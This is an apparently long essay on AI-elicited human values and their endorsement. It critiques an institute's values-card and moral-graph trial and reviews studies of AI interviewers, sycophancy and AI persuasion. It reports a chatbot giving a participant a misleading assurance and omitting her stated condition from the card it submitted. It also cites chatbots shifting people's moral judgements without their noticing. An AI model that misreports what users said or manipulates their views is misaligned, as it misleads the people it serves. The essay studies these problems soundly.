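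Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policy" for each thing a person attends to when making a choice. The chatbot then has to keep only the "constitutive" ones, which the person considers part of living well and not merely a means to something else. It should drop the nurse's attention to salary if she looks at it because she has a mortgage, but keep her attention to a patient's face if noticing fear is part of being the nurse she wants to be. Many cases are less clear, since people can value advancement both for itself and for what it brings, and the chatbot has only a few typed replies to judge from.

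A separate prompt then turns what is left into a values card, with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. One sample card, "Epistemic Humility", lists doubts that arise from the limits of one's methods. Another, "Embodied Authenticity", lists bodily sensations of openness or constriction. The best argument for the format is that two people who say they value honesty might mean these two different things, and a survey that asked them to rank "honesty" would not reveal the difference.

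Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that cards are hard to fake. A person who has never lived by a value won't know what to look for when choosing by it, so someone moved only by a rousing speech would struggle to produce a card. This argument would be more convincing if participants wrote the cards' lists of what to look for themselves, but GPT-4 wrote them, and it can supply what a participant leaves out.

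The one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full illustrates the problem. The participant, a Christian, began by writing that abortion is murder and that a girl considering abortion should do what Jesus would want. When questioned, she recalled how scared she had been when she once thought she was pregnant. She said she had thought mainly of herself then, but now thinks of how others would feel. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing that she never mentioned, and omits the feelings of other people.

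She approved the card on condition that the user was a Christian, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone. She said no. It repeated the assurance, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card omits her condition. The assurance was also misleading. *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, describes the goal as a single model for Republicans, Democrats and people around the world. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group to which all three researchers belong, published the report in October 2023.

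### The story and the vote

The cards alone don't specify what a model should do when two of them conflict. GPT-4 therefore looked for pairs in which one card might be a wiser version of the other, and for each pair wrote a story about someone who moved from the old value to the wiser one. It worked in steps, identifying what both values were really about, what the person now understood about the old value, and how each item on the old card had changed.

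Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone who moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 classified both as being about achievement and personal growth. In its story, the narrator used to push himself to keep to routines, and often felt exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, he read for hours and realized that curiosity could lead to growth in a more enjoyable way.

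Participants read three such stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another for someone in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs to choose by the other. They wrote the prompts so that the stories would suggest this meaning, but they acknowledge that participants may have had another in mind. A pair of cards got a link in the moral graph if most participants agreed that the person had become wiser and few thought the change went the other way. Each link applies to a context that a language model put into words, such as "when advising someone in distress".

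Voters judged curiosity wiser than discipline for a child who lacks motivation, but did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those last two a shift in focus, because the person has decided that something else matters rather than come to understand the first thing better. The nurse's change from comforting patients to preventing falls might be such a shift. If so, the graph would contain no link between them and no advice about which to put first, which seems right if neither is wiser.

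But the astronomy story favors curiosity. Its narrator is already worn out by discipline, and the friend, the shining eyes and the happy ending all come with curiosity. The story is also about a hobby, while the original question was about a boy who wouldn't do his homework. GPT-4 could as easily have written about someone who followed her curiosity from one hobby to the next, never finished anything, and then achieved what she had been missing through discipline. Taylor's test requires that the reverse change would correct nothing, so it would be much better evidence of an improvement if voters accepted the first story and rejected the second. Klingefjord and colleagues list bias in the model among the limits of their method, and say that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

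### Ranking three cards by hand

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them, to find the winning card for each context. They compare it to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking that person the same thing, and so on. In a direct vote, everyone would instead name a candidate, even people who know nobody suitable.

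In an invented example, card A is about sitting with frightened patients, card B is about moving up, and card D is about making sure no patient is left alone on any shift. Three people judge A wiser than B, and two judge D wiser than A. If we count direct votes, A wins with three, D has two and B has none.

PageRank scores each card by the share of time that someone moving among the cards would spend on it. At each step, she has an 85% chance of following a link from her current card to one that voters judged wiser, and a 15% chance of jumping to any of the three cards at random. D has no outgoing links, so from D she always jumps at random.

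Every card gets 0.05 from the 15% of steps that are random jumps (0.15 ÷ 3), plus a third of 0.85 × D from her jumps away from D. B gets nothing else, while A also gets 85% of B's score, and D gets 85% of A's:

- B = 0.05 + (0.85 × D) ÷ 3
- A = B + 0.85 × B = 1.85 × B
- D = B + 0.85 × A = 2.57 × B

The scores must add up to 1, so 5.42 × B = 1. After rounding, B is 0.18, A is 0.34 and D is 0.47. D wins although fewer people voted for it.

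The number of votes does not affect the scores here. They would be the same if three hundred people had judged A wiser than B, because B's only link leads to A however many people support it. A few experienced people can therefore raise the score of a value that most participants have never thought about. A few mistaken people could also do this, although the rules about agreement and the minimum number of votes for each link give some protection.

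The ranking puts D far above B, though nobody compared them. This relies on "wiser than" being transitive, so that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, D is wiser than B. Suppose most people, if asked, judged B wiser than D, perhaps because a nurse has to move up to make sure that every shift has enough staff. The links would then form a circle, each card would score one third, and there would be no winner.

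Transitivity could fail for a single person if each change lost something too small to notice, as when Carlsmith's altruist approves of each chapter of a novel that makes him an egoist. It could also fail because different people voted on different links. The three who preferred A to B may have a low opinion of D, and the two who preferred D to A may never have considered B. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in a footnote, and say that it seems to hold for at least one "step", because most participants accepted their own card's position relative to its neighbours. But that is evidence only about single links, not about whether two links together imply a third.

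### What 500 Americans made of it

The institute recruited 500 people through a website for research participants and matched them to the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to finish. Their interviews and votes produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links.

Almost all participants (97%) reached a values card. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that people can articulate their values if asked the right questions, even when they begin with a slogan. Few participants gave up or left the chatbot unable to write a card. But a finished card doesn't by itself show that a participant articulated their values, because GPT-4 can write a plausible one from almost any conversation. The interview with the Christian participant also ended with a card.

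More impressively, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and those who had opened with ideological statements felt this as strongly as the others. If the chatbot had been talking people out of their convictions, we might expect them to resent it. But many people in Hall and colleagues' park study defended the opposite of the answers they had given, and a tactful summary should be much easier to accept than a reversed answer.

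The way the software merged cards makes this result harder to interpret. After writing a card for a participant, the software looked for a similar one in its existing pool. If a prompt-based check found that the two recorded the same value, it showed her the existing card instead. That is how nearly 500 interviews could yield only 85 values. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked about the merged cards afterwards, 95% of participants felt that theirs represented them well. Perhaps many Americans share a small number of values, or perhaps the cards, like horoscopes, suit many readers because they are general and kindly worded. Showing participants a card from an unrelated interview would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the trial did not do this.

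For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies of 300 Americans each on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The interviewed participants rated their process higher on every question about its legitimacy. The interviews may well have captured more of what people cared about. But people might also prefer fifteen minutes of courteous attention to voting on statements, regardless of how well either method captured their values.

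After the votes, each participant saw her own card beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. When asked whether their card had ended up in a fair position, 89% said yes. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this result as 89% of people with a less wise value endorsing the winning value over their own. But a participant can accept her card's position as fair and still prefer her own value. If the question was only about fairness, the answers are evidence that people trusted the procedure, but weak evidence that they had changed their minds. The abstract describes the final graph as what participants thought fair, but a participant who saw three cards could not judge the positions of all 85.

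Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them. They showed participants cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to use in the one they had chosen. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. The near tie could mean that the values generalize well, or that the cards are so general that the question hardly matters, which would be a problem for a method meant to capture fine detail. The software had also picked these cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own card, which made participants more likely to select cards from the other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that a context such as advising someone in distress can arise in any of the three conversations, and that a card may fit the context closely without being tied to the question.

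The researchers' evidence of fine detail is mostly an illustration. One of them played a parent whose child doesn't want to take his Ritalin, and GPT-4 replied with the help of cards from the graph. They compared its replies with those of Claude 2.1, which used a constitution and kept suggesting that the parent talk to the doctor. The dialogue shows how cards might guide a model, but one conversation with a researcher can't show how often they would improve its answers.

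People were most surprised by how much the voters agreed. The 100 links contained only one small circle, and according to the first report, voters' disagreement about direction eliminated only two of 71 candidate links. The Meaning Alignment Institute concludes that people disagree about values less than they seem to, because they mistake ideological commitments for values.

Disagreement had few chances to appear in the graph, however. There are 3,570 ways to pair 85 values, so 100 links cover at most 3% of them. The 500 people voted on three stories each, for a total of about 1,500 votes, or no more than 15 per link on average. They had also just read stories designed to make each change look like progress.

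The choice of question probably contributed too. The institute notes that Republicans and Democrats agreed on how ChatGPT should respond despite their different views of abortion. People on both sides can easily agree that a chatbot should be gentle with a frightened girl, or help her find someone wise to talk to. The interviewing chatbot also treated "abortion is murder" as a slogan with some value behind it, which set aside the belief that divides the two sides most. The Christian participant meant that belief literally. Under the winning card in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's own conscience and relationship with her faith. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as overcoming ideology, but the participant might think it sacrifices what she believes.

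They also report that PageRank identified expertise. A prompt found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. As votes came in, this card rose towards the top of the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This is what the method should do if women with experience of the decision know more about it. But this is one card on one question, and most of these women had articulated a different value. GPT-4 may also be better at writing persuasive stories that end in informed autonomy than ones that end in obedience to scripture.

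Finally, 75.2% of participants said they had gained respect for the others, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. These figures are encouraging for anyone who hopes to calm political arguments, but participants saw each other's values only through cards and stories that GPT-4 had written. They may have felt some respect for the woman who wrote that abortion is murder because they read the "Religious Adherence" card instead of her own words.

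### After the trial

The trial is three years old, and developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since. A current model would probably detect that a participant had attached a condition to her card, but it might also be better at persuading her to drop the condition.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledged that they had sampled only Americans and did not know whether people in Nigeria or China would converge in the same way. They also noted that they had asked people which values they would use themselves to answer the question, and that a machine giving advice may need different ones. They expected some conflicts to be about power, with no wiser value that both sides could accept, and suggested handling these by a vote or by training separate models. The first report adds that participants had judged only the process, and none had used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment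 Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

In his funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train such a model within four to six months and have paid workers evaluate it, but in his final report on the grant he mentions only that money had come from elsewhere. When he and his colleagues last revised their paper, in April 2024, they were training a model on a larger graph and hoped to know soon whether users would prefer it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* calls a project of this kind a "large-scale synthetic moral graph".

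The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model later in 2024. *WiseLLama-8B* is a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, trained on artificial conversations. The institute produced the replies in them by prompting a language model in steps, first to identify what deserved attention in each user's situation and then to write a suitable reply. WiseLLama-8B therefore learned from a language model's judgments about what people should attend to, not from what the 500 Americans had said. It labels parts of its answers with the values that supposedly inspired them, which makes the answers easier to inspect. But people can give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their answers, and a model's labels may be no more reliable. The institute published no paper with the model, and its list of posts up to August 2025 includes no announcement of a second trial of the graph with human participants.

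Outsiders have said little about the trial itself. In the forum thread *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, one reader liked the interviews but was "a bit dubious" about how far the work would help with AI alignment, and thought the interviews could be just as interesting for groups trying to agree. Other researchers have begun to question people more closely about what a model says they value. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted with a language model, which then answered a questionnaire about values on their behalf. Participants compared charts of the model's answers and their own without knowing which was which. Where the two differed, the researchers asked whether the model had found a blind spot or made a mistake.

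In December 2025, two years after their first report, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values recorded this way could reliably guide an AI system "in ways users would endorse".

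## How to test whether an elicited value is endorsed

To test whether people would endorse the values an interview records, a researcher needs an observable measure of endorsement. Asking people whether a statement represents them is not enough, because they may be approving words that a polite chatbot has just written for them, as in the 2024 trial.

Suppose an interviewer has recorded that the nurse values "being there for patients who have nobody". A researcher could test this statement in four ways, using harder questions drawn from the main accounts of reflection.

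| Test | What the researcher does | The statement passes if | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shows the nurse how the interview produced the statement, including any words the interviewer supplied | She still accepts it | She may be unable to question it, or may disown a good motive, as Huckleberry Finn did |
| Information | Gives her relevant facts, such as how many patients fall at night | She still holds it once she understands them | Facts nobody thought to include, and anything she could learn only by doing the other job |
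| Procedure | Randomly assigns nurses like her to different interviewers and different orders of questions | The assignment makes little difference to the results | A bias that all the interviewers share |
| Improvement | If her value has changed, gives her equally good stories about the change and its reverse | She judges her own change a gain and rejects the reverse | Values that have never changed, and changes that correct one omission and create another |

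A ward sister who believes in frightening junior staff might pass all four tests, so none of them shows whether a value is good.

The ownership test applies Christman's question about a desire's history to an interview of perhaps fifteen minutes. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) used a design that would suit this test. Participants led an interview while a second interviewer added follow-up questions. They judged these questions before and after the researchers revealed that a language model had written them. Similarly, the nurse could rate her statement, read the transcript with the interviewer's contributions marked, and rate the statement again. If her rating fell, she might have realized that the words were never hers, or she might just dislike machines. Running the same test on people whose interviewer was human would help separate these explanations.

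The procedure test needs many people because each person can have only one first interview. Suppose we randomly assign large groups of nurses to two kinds of interview, and 80% put patients first after one kind but 50% do after the other. At least 30% of these nurses would then have answered differently in the other interview, but we wouldn't know which nurses they were or which of their two answers to believe. Even if the percentages were equal, the interviews could have affected individual answers, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

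AI interviewers can also behave differently even when they run on the same language model. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), five AI interviewers questioned 450 people on topics such as weight management. All five used the same model and followed the same guides, but one repeated itself so much that a participant complained it had asked the same question six times, while another moved on once it had enough detail. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reports that changing a model's instructions can greatly alter the questions it asks. A researcher should therefore vary both the instructions and the model, since interviewers that share a model may share its biases.

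### One study, three percentages

Suppose a researcher interviews 200 people and gives each of them a one-sentence statement of a value. 190 people approve their statement immediately. Four weeks later, everyone sees their statement beside a plausible alternative, and 130 choose their own. The researcher then presents the strongest objection she can find to each person's statement, and 110 people say they still hold the value. She could truthfully report that 95%, 65% or 55% of participants endorsed their values, depending on which test she used.

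The 95% is the share of people who found the statement acceptable when they first read it, without anything to compare it to. If 85% would also have approved a statement from a stranger's interview, little of the approval was due to their own interviews.

The 65% is the share of people who preferred their own statement to one alternative after a delay. Guessing alone would give 50%. Suppose 60 of 200 participants firmly recognize their value and the other 140 have no idea. About half of those 140 will pick their own statement by luck, which brings the total to 130, or 65%. So as few as 30% of the participants might have had a stable preference. The figure also depends on the alternative offered. The nurse would easily reject "being admired by my colleagues", but might hesitate over "making sure no patient on any shift is left alone". If she chose the second, she might still value what she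 originally said.

Of the 200 people, 110 (55%) kept their value under criticism. A higher figure would not necessarily be better, because some of the 90 who gave up their value may have heard a good reason to, and some of those who kept theirs may not have listened to the criticism.

The three pass rates show only that between 15% and 55% of people passed every test. Ten people failed the first test, 70 the second and 90 the third. If nobody failed more than one, 170 people failed a test and only 30 (15%) passed all three. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 110 (55%) passed all three. To give the actual figure, the researcher would have to publish how individuals did across the tests. Even then she would know nothing about ownership, because she never told anyone how the interview had produced their statement.

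### When a language model asks the questions

Research on AI interviewers has mostly measured how much people say and how useful it is. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained person or a small language model. The model asked more than twice as many questions, and the students who talked to it wrote about 65% more. Raters detected no difference in how specific the answers were, though the study was too small to rule out a fairly large one. However long and specific the nurse's answer is, she might never have thought of it if the interviewer had not suggested it.

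Ivey and colleagues did count leading questions, which they define as those that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. Recognizing one takes judgement, and their experienced raters agreed with each other only moderately. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) illustrates the risk of such questions. Its language-model interviewer simulates how a conversation might continue and favours directions that should bring up new themes. In one trial run with another language model playing a lawyer, it invited the lawyer to think of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'" for legal reasoning, and the reply began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning".

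A real lawyer might have objected to the phrase. But if an interviewer asked the nurse to think of staying on the ward as a kind of loyalty, she could easily reply that she stays out of loyalty, and her card would then record loyalty as something she had said. She might not complain even if the word felt wrong. Ivey and colleagues found that people who were uncomfortable with a question often reported it or left a note afterwards instead of telling the interviewer. An ownership test should therefore give people a private way to object.

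An interviewer could also make the opposite mistake and agree with everything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work which found that users become more confident when language models tend to agree with them. If an interviewer praised whatever the nurse said first, she might become surer of it without examining it. Her confidence four weeks later would then be poor evidence that she had reflected.

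The most thorough evidence on opinion change comes from tests of AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for hours. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

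We can't infer from these results how far an ordinary interview would move anyone. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and the control group chatted about something non-political, so no group had a neutral interview about the same policy. The AI's advantage also seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An interviewer who mostly asks questions makes few claims, so we should not expect a similar effect.

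The results matter more for the tests than for the interview, because a language model that explains the relevant facts or puts the strongest objection is acting as a persuader, not an interviewer. In the experiments, whether participants felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Some of the 90 people who gave up their value in the hypothetical study might have done so only because they heard more claims than they could check. It would be safer to give everyone the same short, fact-checked text, followed by an equally long reply from someone who holds the value.

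Waiting before retesting people would also help, because the effects of persuasion can fade, though four weeks may be too short. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

Moral judgements may be slower to recover from persuasion. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below it. On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 two weeks later, while the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral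 terms hardly moved.

The shifts could be partly due to drift, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The comparison ratings would not reveal this drift, because they averaged high and low scores together. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an attempt to persuade her and still find it unconvincing. But if the shifts are real, someone could pass a two-week retention test with a judgement that came from a chatbot.

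An AI system can influence people without arguing for anything. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues asked 336 people whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the question in terms of particular values chose different budgets from those whose chatbot was neutral. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. According to Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), the summaries were factually correct and the questions that prompted them were neutral. A values card is also a summary, and it may influence its reader even if every line is accurate.

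However, a change of opinion after a conversation is not always a sign of influence. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, but so did 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Some of the second group may have thought about the topic for the first time. To measure the interviewer's effect, a researcher could interview half the participants, have the other half spend the same amount of time writing alone about their values, and compare the two groups some months later.

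### Finding a value or helping to make one

All this looks like contamination if the nurse already had a definite value before the interview, because the interviewer's job would then be to elicit it without adding anything. But if the nurse had only a few memories, some unease and a liking for certain patients, there was no finished value to contaminate.

Psychologists have good evidence that people sometimes construct an answer when asked for one. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, so their two answers can't both have come from a single ranking they already had. The nurse might similarly choose the ward when asked where she would be happier, and the post when asked what salary would make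 her turn it down.

Few people care about a bet as much as the nurse cares about her patients, though, and someone who thinks the interview discovered her values can point to what she did before it. She sat with frightened patients for eleven years and refused courses that would have taken her away from them. An interview can change how she describes those years, but not what she did. A researcher could therefore ask her colleagues what she notices on a shift and what upsets her, before showing them her card. If their accounts match the card, the interviewer probably did not invent its contents. Her colleagues could tell us less about how she would rank comfort against preventing falls, since she may never have had to choose.

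Charles Taylor's view of articulation lies between discovery and construction. He thought that putting an evaluation into words can change it, but that some formulations are more faithful than others. The nurse might feel slightly different about staying depending on whether she said "I stay because I'm loyal" or "I stay because nobody else will sit with them." But she could still recognize that the first was wrong, for instance if she would happily move to another hospital with equally lonely patients.

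On this view, helping someone articulate a value need not distort it. Edelman and colleagues hope, for example, for an AI assistant that works out that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". If she had been struggling to say this, the assistant has helped her. But hardly anyone would choose a phrase as unappealing as "longevity optimization", and she may have meant that she wants to live to see her grandchildren grow up. The assistant should at least offer her an equally attractive alternative and let her reject both.

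Interviewers disagree about how much to challenge people. Ivey and colleagues mention a distinction between "doxastic" interviews, which gather people's opinions and experiences, and "epistemic" ones, which press people to justify what they say. Leading questions are usually a fault in a doxastic interview, but an epistemic interviewer may ask them on purpose. Both kinds could be useful with the nurse, as long as the record states which kind she had. It would be misleading for a researcher to present the outcome of an argument as what the nurse thought all along.

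If two equally careful interviewers would have led the nurse to different values, and she would have accepted either one after reading the transcript, then the value she ended up with is partly the interviewer's work. It could still be hers, just as a conviction she owes to a good friend is hers, but the researcher couldn't claim to have discovered what she valued before they met. A developer should be even more cautious, because one AI interviewer can talk to millions of people. If it nudges them all towards loyalty, the public will appear in the survey to care about loyalty.

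### When a prediction contradicts her

Suppose the nurse tells the hospital that she wants the management post, but a language model given her interview predicts that she would prefer to stay on the ward if she thought about it properly. The hospital has to decide whether to act on her statement or the prediction.

Such a prediction would currently be poor. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflicted, and another model tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer scored 40.7%. In 85% of the audited errors, nothing in the transcript favored the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help the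 model predict personality types, but they didn't reveal how people would decide.

Interviews about more similar decisions might predict answers better. But these participants answered on the spot, and predicting what they would think after weeks of reflection is probably harder. Researchers could also rarely check such a prediction, because few people reflect for that long under observation.

Even a good predictor would often be wrong about the people it flagged as likely to change their minds. Imagine 100 nurses who say they want such a post, 20 of whom would change their minds on reflection. A model correctly flags 80% of those 20, which is 16 nurses, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 80, which is also 16. Half of the nurses it flags would therefore have stood by what they said. The hospital would wrong these 16 nurses if it withdrew its offer from everyone flagged, but would inconvenience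 them very little if it asked everyone flagged to take another week.

The risk of a bad prediction is only one reason to defer to what the nurse says now. By Enoch's argument about sovereignty, even a perfect forecast of her approval would not transfer the decision to the hospital. She can also correct people who act on what she says, whereas someone who relies on her imagined approval can dismiss her protests as insufficiently reflective. Isaiah Berlin warned in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that once rulers claim to know what people's "real" selves want, they can bully actual people in the name of those selves. Edelman and colleagues observe that companies and governments have already learned to exploit people under the guise of serving their preferences. A hospital short of ward nurses would likewise have a motive to believe that this nurse really wanted to stay.

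On the other hand, what she says now may reflect other people's influence more than her own view. If a recruiter has just spent an hour telling her that the ward is a dead end, taking her at her word in effect lets the recruiter decide. She may also be exhausted after a run of night shifts. And people sometimes ask others in advance to disregard what they say later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. If the nurse had told her husband to make her wait until Sunday before accepting any offer, he would respect her by making her wait, even if she shouted at him on Friday.

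But the husband has her actual instructions, and the sailors had orders from Ulysses, so neither was relying on a prediction. If the recruiter misled her, the remedy is to tell her what he got wrong and ask again. The case for deferring therefore seems stronger to me as long as somebody can still ask her, and the objections are mainly reasons to ask her more carefully.

Predictions still have some use. A friend can say, "I think you'll regret this." An AI assistant that is about to send her acceptance could first remind her of what she said about patients who have nobody, as long as it then sends the letter if she tells it to. These steps need only a modestly reliable prediction, because she can ignore them. Turning down the post on her behalf would need her permission, however reliable the prediction was. If she were unconscious and a doctor had to choose between two treatments that night,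 a prediction of what she would endorse might be the best guide available, but it would not contradict anything she was saying at the time.
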